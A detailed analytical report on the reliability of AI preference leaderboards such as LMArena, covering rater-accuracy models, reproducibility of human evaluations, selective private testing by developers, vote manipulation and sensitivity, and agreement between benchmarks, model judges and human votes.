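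$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ picks A}) = \eta_k\, p + (1 - \eta_k)(1 - p)$$

If model A's true win rate against model B is 70% and a rater is right 90% of the time, the rater will pick A in 66% of comparisons. This total includes the cases where A is better and the rater is right (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) and those where B is better and the rater is wrong (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). An ordinary fit to such votes would show A leading by 115 Arena points instead of 147.

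A rater with an $\eta$ of 0.5 picks each side half the time regardless of the answers, so their votes don't affect the scores. A rater with an $\eta$ near 0 almost always picks the worse answer, perhaps because they misunderstood which button to press, so Crowd-BT counts each of their votes in reverse. A filter would discard both raters, even though the second rater's votes are informative.

The Crowd-BT algorithm first finds the scores that best fit the votes, treating all raters as perfect. It then holds the scores fixed and estimates each rater's accuracy from how often the rater's choices match them. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. The starting point matters because a ranking judged by good raters and the reverse ranking judged by bad ones can fit the votes equally well. If most raters might be unreliable, the evaluator needs some pairs with known answers. Chen,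 Bennett and colleagues also gave every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against the same invented opponent, which keeps the score of an unbeaten item finite.

Crowd-BT suits a paid panel better than Arena. The Arena log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu used had 1.8 million blind battles and about 492,000 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four votes per identifier, which is too few to estimate a person's accuracy. The most active 1% of voters on the fixed pairs cast about 70 votes each, which is enough to spot someone who clicks at random but not to tell a good voter from a very good one.

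Crowd-BT also assumes that every pair has a true preference that a rater either reports or gets wrong. This is reasonable when raters judge which of two texts is harder to read, but less so when they judge which of two poems is better. If most people like long answers, someone who consistently prefers short ones will look inaccurate, and the model will give that person's votes less weight, which may make the results more repeatable but less representative.

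Later versions relax some of these assumptions. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes several, including models that estimate raters' systematic biases as well as their competence. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds prior assumptions to a Bradley–Terry model with raters of varying quality, which can keep a few unlucky votes from making a new rater look unreliable. Before relying on any of these models, an evaluator should check whether the raters the model marks down make factual mistakes or merely have unusual tastes.

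### What another team needs

Researchers can repeat a preference study by recomputing the scores from the same votes, asking new people to judge the same answers, or running the models again. Each method requires different materials, and Arena releases some of them.

| Material | What it allows | What is public for Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking code | Recomputing scores | The Arena-Rank package |
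| Votes | Recomputing scores | A fraction of them, including a log of 1.8 million battles from 2023–24 |
| Prompts and answers | Asking new people to judge the same answers | None in that log, though some smaller releases include prompts |
| Exact model versions | Producing new answers | Model names, but 23 of the 129 in the log could refer to a changing model |
| Voting page | Giving new raters the same task | The history of the page's code for 2023–24 |

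Arena argues that its code and public data let anyone audit the leaderboard, though current scores also depend on unreleased votes. It has also logged changes to its method since July 2025 and publishes a list of retired models, which helps outsiders understand why a ranking changed.

The 2023–24 log omits the text of prompts and answers, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu had to rely on LMSYS's difficulty labels and couldn't show old answers to new raters. Saved answers are especially valuable because models get withdrawn. Arena requires a listed model to stay available for only 30 days after launch. Releasing conversations can expose personal details that people put in their prompts, so Arena uses software to remove these before sharing data.

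### What happened when researchers repeated evaluations

Language researchers have tried to repeat smaller human evaluations, often with poor results. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) examined 116 papers from 2018 to 2022, leaving out studies that would be too expensive to repeat or need rare specialists. Only about 5% of the papers included enough detail for another team to repeat the evaluation. After writing to the papers' authors up to three times, Belz and colleagues had the information they needed for 20 papers.

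Papers often omitted basic details. In a random sample of 26 experiments from other papers, the number of participants was clear in 14, and whether they had received instructions or worked examples was clear in only three. Many papers did report agreement between raters, but this is weak evidence that a new group would reach the same conclusions, because raters in one study can agree simply because they all saw the same misleading instruction.

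Belz and colleagues also collected results from six repeat studies. Scores in the repeats tended to correlate with the original scores, but usually not strongly. None of the repeats that compared rankings matched the original order of systems on every criterion. The closest match came from a simple task in which people sorted texts into two categories. The largest discrepancy was in a study that asked people how strongly they preferred one text to another. This suggests that comparisons are not always repeatable, but it is weak evidence because the original study had 25 raters and the repeat had 11.

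Some results fail to repeat because the original study was too small. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated an evaluation of how fluent generated text was. It also asked the same people again at different times, recruited a broader group and tried a different definition of fluency. It concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its task may have been quite ambiguous.

Other studies contain mistakes. Thomson, Reiter and Belz, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, reported flaws in every experiment they had chosen to repeat. Some researchers had loaded the wrong systems' outputs, dropped participants without a rule set in advance or reported incorrect numbers. Arena's large vote counts protect its established models from having too few ratings, but not from mistakes such as attaching the wrong model's name to an answer. Outsiders would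 struggle to find such a mistake without seeing the answers.

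## Selective testing, manipulation and unstable rankings

An Arena entry can mislead readers even when every vote is credited to the correct model. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place, but it wasn't the version Meta had released.

### Llama 4 Maverick

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of 5 April, highlighted an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. This put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta acknowledged in small print that it had optimised this version "for conversationality", and it released a different version for download.

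Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025). Many models had nearly equal scores, so the 30-place gap probably overstates the difference in quality. Style control would still have given readers little warning of the gap, because it lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth.

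In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena blamed Meta for not making it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Meta also denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on benchmark questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

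The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules, which are now stricter. A company that wants a score before its model is public must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model.

### Private tests of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested far more than one unreleased model on Arena. The paper audited Arena using records of 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began asking questions after one of those models seemed to come up less often than its rivals. Cohere therefore had an interest in the outcome, but it also had data that most outsiders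 lack, including the prompts Arena had sent to its models.

The researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the codenamed models to their developers. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the smaller company Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. A company could see how each of its variants scored, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

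Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. At least four of Cohere's nine were experiments for the audit. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear. Academic laboratories may have had fewer variants to test, or may not have known they could test several.

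Arena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so a company can't simply report its highest test score. Willison found this unconvincing, because the company can decide what to release after seeing the scores.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a company tests 10 equally good variants, and each Arena score has a standard error of 10 points, which is about what 1,200 decisive votes give. The scores will differ by chance, and the company releases whichever variant comes out on top. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected gain from testing $N$ variants is

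$$\text{gain} = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error, $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single draw falls below $x$. The integral averages over every possible top score, weighting each by the chance that one variant gets it and the other $N-1$ score lower. For 10 variants the integral is 1.54, so luck alone adds about 15 points to the released model's starting score.

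| Variants tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain with about 1,200 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. A 15-point lead corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of just about 52%, but only 7 points separated the top two models on the leaderboard of 22 November 2026.

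Cohere tried this on the real site by entering the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different codenames. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks its best score benefits from this noise. With standard errors of about 11 points, the scores of two identical models will differ by 12 points on average.

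The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper reports inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants would differ. Arena simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The table gives 14 points for that case, and allowing for ties would lower it to about 12, so Arena's figure is a credible estimate of the gain from luck alone.

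However, companies rarely test identical variants. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10, the highest-scoring of 10 variants will score about 34 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points reflect a real difference, and 7 are luck. In a second experiment, Cohere entered two versions of Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in its internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, a wider gap than chance alone usually produces, and nine models ranked between them.

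Arena sees nothing wrong with the real part of the gain, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is partly reasonable, because the chosen variant is better at winning Arena votes and users may benefit. But the experimental Maverick was also good at winning votes, and Meta released a different model. Selection can also put a company whose models are weaker on average ahead of a rival that tested only one. A reader who took the ranking as a comparison of the two companies' general ability would then be wrong, even if it were based on millions of votes.

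A lucky bonus, unlike a real difference, shrinks as new votes come in. If a model keeps its 1,200 test votes and collects 2,000 more after release, an expected 15-point bonus shrinks to about 6. Dropping the test votes would remove the bonus at once. Arena can restrict a score to newer votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July.

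### Who gets the prompts

A company whose models appear often on Arena also sees more of its users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that the 83 open-weight models in the audit, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and that 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

LMArena disputed the last figure, saying that open models made up 40.9% and that the researchers had left out families such as Llama and Gemma. The two sides mostly differ over what "open" means. The audit's two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

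Several practices contributed to the imbalance. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from Reka. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. A developer that ran its model on its own servers received every prompt sent to it, while one that relied on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles.

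LMArena said it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is sensible for a chat website, and it need not distort the scores directly, because LMArena adjusts for how often each pair of models is compared. But developers of those models receive more user prompts, which can help them prepare their next models.

Developers can use old Arena prompts to prepare for later tests because visitors repeat themselves. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-exchange conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average. Of the December prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Arena's prompts are therefore fresher than those in a fixed benchmark, but a developer with one month's prompts has already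 seen some of the next month's.

### Training on Arena data

To measure how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples from Arena. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

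| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the benefit was specific to Arena. They called their estimate conservative because they had limited access to Arena data, and larger companies probably have much more.

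LMArena fairly objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that was measured on existing models and might not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The model may partly have learned to write answers that the judge, GPT-4o, rates highly.

The MMLU result is also only weak evidence that the gain was narrow. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it is a poor measure of improvement in open-ended conversation, which Arena data would be expected to teach. A more informative test would have had human raters judge the three copies' answers to open-ended prompts from another source. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps a model win on Arena's prompts, but it doesn't show how much of the gain users elsewhere would notice.

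### Retired models

Arena can't keep every old model in its battles. By spring 2025 it had officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. The 205 included 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of proprietary ones. The researchers described open models as far more likely to be retired. That is a little strong for a difference of 8 or 9 percentage points, though a proprietary model was over one and a half times as likely to stay.

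Retiring models can distort the scores if visitors' questions change. The audit found that English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly half between April 2023 and January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired in 2023 would have received few Russian prompts, so its score would barely reflect that ability.

Retiring a model can also raise or lower the rankings of the models that stay. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Early battles mostly used the first task and later ones the second. When D stayed throughout, B's later losses offset its early wins. When D retired halfway, B kept the wins and avoided the losses, so B ranked too high and D too low. The researchers chose win rates that would make the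 distortion large, and the simulation shows how it works but doesn't measure its effect on Arena's actual ranking.

Arena's current policy states that reweighting the votes keeps its scores unbiased however often it shows each model. This claim is too broad when the prompts are changing, because reweighting can't supply votes on new prompts for two models that are no longer compared with each other.

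### How the rules have changed

LMArena revised its policy on 27 May 2025, about a month after the audit, and the current version dates from April 2026.

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private variants | Any number, if the site has room | Any number, if the site has room |
| Warning on scores from private tests | "Provisional", only if more than 10 variants ran in parallel | "Preliminary", for any model first tested anonymously |
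| When the warning ends | After 2,000 fresh votes | After "enough" fresh votes |
| Votes before listing | 3,000, or fewer if the margin is narrow enough | At least 1,000, typically more |
| How often models appear | Extra weight for new models, the top 10 and the best model from each leading company | Roughly equal, with more for new and leading models |
| Retired models | Public list from 15 June 2025 | Public list |
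| Votes released | All votes behind the public ranking, from 1 July 2025 | A fraction of the data |

The "preliminary" tag that Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 is a clear improvement because it covers every model that Arena first tested anonymously. Under the May rule, a company could test exactly 10 variants and get no warning on its score, even though luck might have added 10 or 15 points. However, the lower minimum of 1,000 votes makes chance differences larger, and a requirement of "enough" votes is harder for an outsider to check than a fixed 2,000.

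Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every private variant and to set a public limit on how many variants each developer can test at once, such as three. Arena has done neither, and a developer can still withdraw an unreleased model before its test is finished. There is a reasonable case for letting companies experiment without publishing every failure, but Arena could at least state how many variants a company tested before each release. Readers could then estimate how much luck contributed to the model's score, which they can't do from the tag alone.

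Private testing may also take up a large share of visitors' votes. The current policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles involve only public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model.

In May 2025, LMArena promised to publish every vote behind its public ranking, but its stated policy on releasing votes has since become less generous.

### When a couple of votes decide first place

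Even if every company tested only one model, first place could depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model ranked first on Arena. That is one or two votes in a set of 50,000, roughly the size of one they analysed.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to one model's lead over another. For models A and B, the contribution of vote $t$ is approximately

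$$(e_A - e_B)^{\top} H^{-1} x_t \,(y_t - p_t)$$

The last factor is the difference between the vote's result and the result the scores predicted, so upsets count for more. The vector $x_t$ marks the two models compared, and $e_A - e_B$ picks out A's lead over B. The matrix $H$ is the one used for Arena's margins of error, and its inverse gives more influence to votes on models with little other data. The researchers removed the votes that did most to keep A ahead, then refitted all the scores to check that the order had changed. This refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search can miss others.

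This result is less alarming than it sounds because the method selects the most influential votes to remove. Removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The method also works best on near-ties, and Huang and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores.

Suppose model A has won half of its 3,000 decisive votes and leads model B by a small margin. The table shows roughly how many of A's wins someone would have to delete to erase its lead, if the other models' scores stay the same.

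| A's lead | Wins to delete | Share of A's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| 7 points | 60 | 2% |
| 35 points | 274 | 9% |
| 100 points | 657 | 22% |

If B has as many votes as A, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 18 points, so readers could already have seen from the confidence intervals that a lead of 0.2 or 7 points was unreliable. Losing a few votes would not reverse a lead of 100 points, so the ranking of strong models above weak ones can hold even when a few votes decide first place.

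The percentage can also make a ranking look more fragile than it is. On the November 2026 leaderboard, 0.003% of the 9.2 million votes would be 277 votes. Most of the 9.2 million votes involve neither of the top two models, so 277 could be a substantial share of the votes on a recently added leader.

Huang and colleagues also tested rankings of models that search the web or build websites, and most of the platforms were sensitive to the removal of a very small share of votes. Neither AI judges nor crowds produced consistently more sensitive rankings. MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of questions, was notably more robust. The researchers attribute this to its expert raters and carefully written prompts. Their explanation is plausible, but wider gaps between the models it compared could have the same effect, and expert raters can't separate two equally good models.

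The two answers in each influential vote tended to be similar in content, so many of these votes may have been close calls that another visitor would have decided differently. Someone choosing between the top two models should treat them as tied and decide on price, speed or a trial with their own prompts.

### Vote manipulation

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious risk than a few votes that could have gone either way, because dishonest votes can all push in the same direction. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites research by Min and colleagues (2025) in which a few hundred added votes could change Arena's top rankings. Other studies have found that the blind test doesn't fully prevent people from favouring a chosen model. These results show that manipulation is feasible, but they are not evidence that anyone has changed the public ranking this way.

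The example above helps explain why a few hundred votes could be enough. A model near the top with only 3,000 votes can gain several places from a few dozen extra wins. Each dishonest vote has less effect as the number of honest votes grows.

In its May 2025 policy, LMArena listed bot detection, daily vote limits and a delay before publishing results among its defences, and said it was considering optional user accounts. It added the filter for anomalous voters that September. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these measures work, and Arena has good reason not to publish every detail, because that would help people evade them. It could instead let independent researchers test the defences in private and publish how many dishonest votes got through.

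## How well benchmarks and model judges track human preference

Votes are slow to collect, and keeping out dishonest ones takes constant work. If an easier measure ranked models in the same order, an evaluator could use it instead. The two main candidates are benchmarks and *model judges*, which are AI models that grade or compare answers in place of people. Votes are worth collecting if they reliably pick up something useful that the easier measure misses. A difference in rankings isn't enough to show this, because it may come from chance or from voters' biases.

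### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. The table compares five models on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, a composite from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, and on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 October 2026. The ranks count only these five models.

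| Model | Index score | Index rank | Arena score | Arena rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 1 | 1,503.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 2 | 1,490.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 3 | 1,503.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | 4 | 1,495.6 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 5 | 1,485.1 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation uses the sum of the last column, which is 10. For $n$ models with rank differences $d$,

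$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{60}{120} = 0.5$$

Kendall's tau instead compares the order of each pair of models. The five models form ten pairs, and the two lists agree on seven and disagree on three, so tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. A third measure, Pearson's correlation, measures how close the scores themselves come to a straight line when plotted against each other.

Correlations from so few models are unreliable. Claude Fable 5 leads Fable 5.1 by a tenth of a point on Arena, and swapping them would raise Spearman's correlation from 0.5 to 0.7. Two random orders of five models would have a correlation of 0.5 or more about 22% of the time. The lists disagree on three pairs of models, and only one pair, Fable 5 and Opus 5, has a clear winner on Arena, with a gap of 12 points and a margin of error of about 6. Some models' settings also differed between the lists, including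 the reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A high correlation over a long list of models can hide disagreement about the best ones. Suppose two rankings of 20 models agree on the bottom 15 but put the top five in exactly opposite orders. Spearman's correlation is still 0.97, because both rankings separate the strong models from the weak ones, but a buyer choosing among the top five would find that the rankings contradict each other. A correlation over the full list therefore doesn't show how well the rankings agree within the narrow range near the top that most buyers care about.

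### What the Llama 2 study found

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Meta, compared benchmarks with human ratings task by task in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing*. They used four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models from 2023, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters.

Paid annotators compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer Llama) to 7 (strongly prefer GPT-3.5). The data covered 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, with at least three annotators for each comparison. The prompts covered factual questions, writing, code, reasoning, advice and safety. Each model received 55 human scores, which the researchers compared with its results on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

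Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human scores. Those with the strongest correlations included HellaSwag, the science exam ARC, the reading test RACE, and several sections of MMLU, such as nutrition and sociology. OpenBookQA, COPA, and most of SciBench, a set of university science problems, correlated weakly or not at all.

These results are limited because the study compared only four models, which came from one family and differed mainly in size. Any test that larger models do better on will therefore correlate with any rating that also rises with size. Two unrelated measures will also put four models in the same order by chance once in 24 tries, which would give about 370 perfect matches among the study's 8,800 pairs of scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, but three is the maximum possible with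 four models.

Among the exceptions, human ratings for safety, and for prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, were negatively correlated with most benchmarks. An evaluator who predicted human safety ratings from an average of these benchmarks would probably have ranked the four models in reverse order. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety tests weren't very good. Ratings for help with language and for open question answering were uncorrelated with most benchmarks.

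Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the human scores from the benchmarks by fitting a formula to three models and testing it on the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but the formula had about 150 inputs and was fitted to only three models. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

### Voice assistants

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a newer study by Gan, Held and Yang, covers more varied models. In it, 776 people in the United States each talked for ten minutes to a voice assistant running on one of seven models. Some chatted freely, while others had a goal, such as booking a flight. Afterwards, they all graded the assistant from 1 to 6 on overall satisfaction and four narrower questions. The researchers compared the average grades with the models' scores on 40 benchmark tasks containing almost 16,000 items.

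| Model | Average satisfaction (1–6) | Benchmark score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 4.98 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o mini, with separate speech software | 4.51 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 0.575 |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 3.69 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox | 3.34 | 0.384 |

Pearson's correlation between the two columns is 0.85, but with only seven models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.98. Without Ultravox, the weakest model, the correlation falls to 0.72, and among the four models people liked best it is 0.18. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence, but one would expect this drop if benchmarks are better at identifying poor assistants than at ranking good ones.

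GPT-4o audio and Qwen3-Omni have the same benchmark score, but people gave GPT-4o audio a satisfaction grade 0.77 points higher, more than four times the standard error of the difference. Chance errors in the grades can't explain much of the overall mismatch between benchmark scores and satisfaction grades. With about 111 conversations per model, such errors would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.97.

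Comments from dissatisfied users suggest what the benchmarks left out. About 43% complained of robotic speech, 19% of stilted conversation and 17% of long-winded answers, while only 9% mentioned poor speech recognition. People notice these faults within a minute of talking to an assistant, but tests that check for correct answers mostly don't detect them. Even so, overall satisfaction correlated more strongly with grades for response quality (0.77) and task completion (0.78) than with grades for naturalness (0.63).

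Gan and colleagues then looked for a combination of benchmark items that would predict satisfaction better than a plain average. They used ridge regression, which gives each item a weight and discourages large weights, because with 100 items and only a handful of models, countless sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. Predictions from 100 selected items had a correlation of 0.978 with the satisfaction grades, compared with 0.949 for a regression on all the items.

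These figures are inflated because Gan and colleagues fitted the weights to six models at a time, leaving out the seventh, but calculated each correlation across all seven, including the six used for fitting. They acknowledge this and use the figures only to compare one regression with another. They also report that weighted selections of more than ten items beat unweighted scores on the left-out models. That is better evidence that weights learned from preferences can help, but it still depends on people's grades of seven models.

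The authors suggest that developers could use the weighted items to estimate how people will receive a new model without paying for another user study. This seems reasonable for a small update to one of the seven models. A new kind of assistant might annoy people in a way that none of the seven did, and the weights could not reflect that.

### Where two current rankings differ

Votes and benchmarks differ more sharply for the leading text models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives Arena's text ranking for 16–22 November. Artificial Analysis (2026) released results for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, placing it third on the current version of its index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column gives positions on Arena's separate ranking of models as agents, taken from 杨's *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (2026).

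| Model | Arena text ranking | Artificial Analysis index | Arena agent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st (1,527) | Just below Neon | 4th |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd (1,520) | Nine points below Carbon | 11th |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd (1,513) | 3rd | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th (1,503) | 1st | 1st |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index but comes last of these four in the text votes. Neon and Carbon also swap places, though they are close on both lists. The disagreement is smaller than the ranks suggest, because Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 24 points in the text votes and so should win about 53% of the decisive votes between them.

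Arena's agent ranking, launched in June 2026, is based on what happens during people's real tasks, such as whether they download the files an agent makes, ask it to try again or express disapproval. It puts the four models in the same order as the index, so the text votes and the index probably differ mainly because they cover different work. Artificial Analysis says its index combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, several of which involve long tasks. Most text votes follow a short exchange, which reveals little about whether a model can work through a difficult project.

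The text votes therefore add little to the index for someone choosing an agent, and may mislead them. They are more useful to someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions, which the index mostly doesn't test.

Comparisons like this go out of date quickly, and sometimes the test changes more than the models do. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August with a score of 63, but scored 51 on version 4.3, after Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, therefore records the date and index version with every score. Anyone calculating a correlation between the index and Arena should do the same and avoid mixing scores from different versions.

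### Model judges

A model judge can rate open-ended answers that have no answer key, so its ratings should track human preference more closely than scores on benchmarks with fixed answers do. It also costs far less than collecting human ratings. When LMSYS (2023) released two human preference datasets that July, it cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on such data for Llama 2.

The researchers behind Arena built two tests that use model judges to approximate its votes. The first was MT-Bench, in 2023, and the paper that introduced it reported that its usual judge, GPT-4, agreed strongly with people. LMSYS released two datasets. One contained 3,000 expert judgements of MT-Bench answers, which let other researchers test their own judges, and the other contained 33,000 Arena conversations with votes.

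Arena-Hard followed in 2024. Its second version has 500 prompts on subjects such as software, mathematics and logic, plus 250 for creative writing.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) lists three biases that earlier research had established in model judges. Like some human voters, judges can favour longer answers (verbosity bias) or answers in a particular position (position bias). Evaluators can reduce position bias by asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Judges also tend to favour their own answers (self-preference bias), which is a problem in a ranking that includes the judge.

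Some of these biases can make a judge look better than it is. If voters and the judge both favor long answers, the judge will predict the votes well for that reason alone. A high correlation with Arena therefore shows that a judge can reproduce the choices of Arena's voters, including their mistakes, but not that the judge or the voters pick the more accurate answer.

Combining several model judges may track human preference better than using one. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) found that a learned combination of ten judges beat the best single judge, though the preferences came from AI models playing different characters rather than from people.

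Judging is easier when a model only has to check an answer against a known correct one, as in some benchmarks. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the grading model for each of three tests in its index with a newer one, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgement. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. These small changes are reassuring about graders in general, but a difference of 2.7 points can still change the order of closely ranked models.

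### The choice of reference model

Comparing every pair of models takes many more matchups as the list grows. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, while comparing one reference model with the other 21 takes only 21 matchups. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use a reference model for this reason. To test how much the choice of reference matters, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judges compare all 231 pairs on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, for about 866,000 comparisons. They then calculated the ranking each of the 22 models would have produced as the reference.

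With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average Kendall correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.48, meaning the two rankings agreed on the order of 74% of model pairs. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.54 for 18 of the 22 reference models. It was lowest (0.32) with OpenAI's o3 as the reference and highest (0.58) with Qwen3 32B. A summary table in the same paper gives the extremes as 0.37 and 0.56, so the exact range is uncertain, but in both versions the choice of reference model has a large effect.

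The strongest model in the group, o3, was the worst reference. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when two models both lose to o3, those losses are little evidence of which one is better. A very weak reference causes the same problem because both models usually beat it. The best references were mostly in the middle of the ranking.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the judge reaches different verdicts when it compares each model with the reference model. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share they found. If one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That requires about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the reference, or 1,010 with o3-mini.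 Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, which is too few with either reference.

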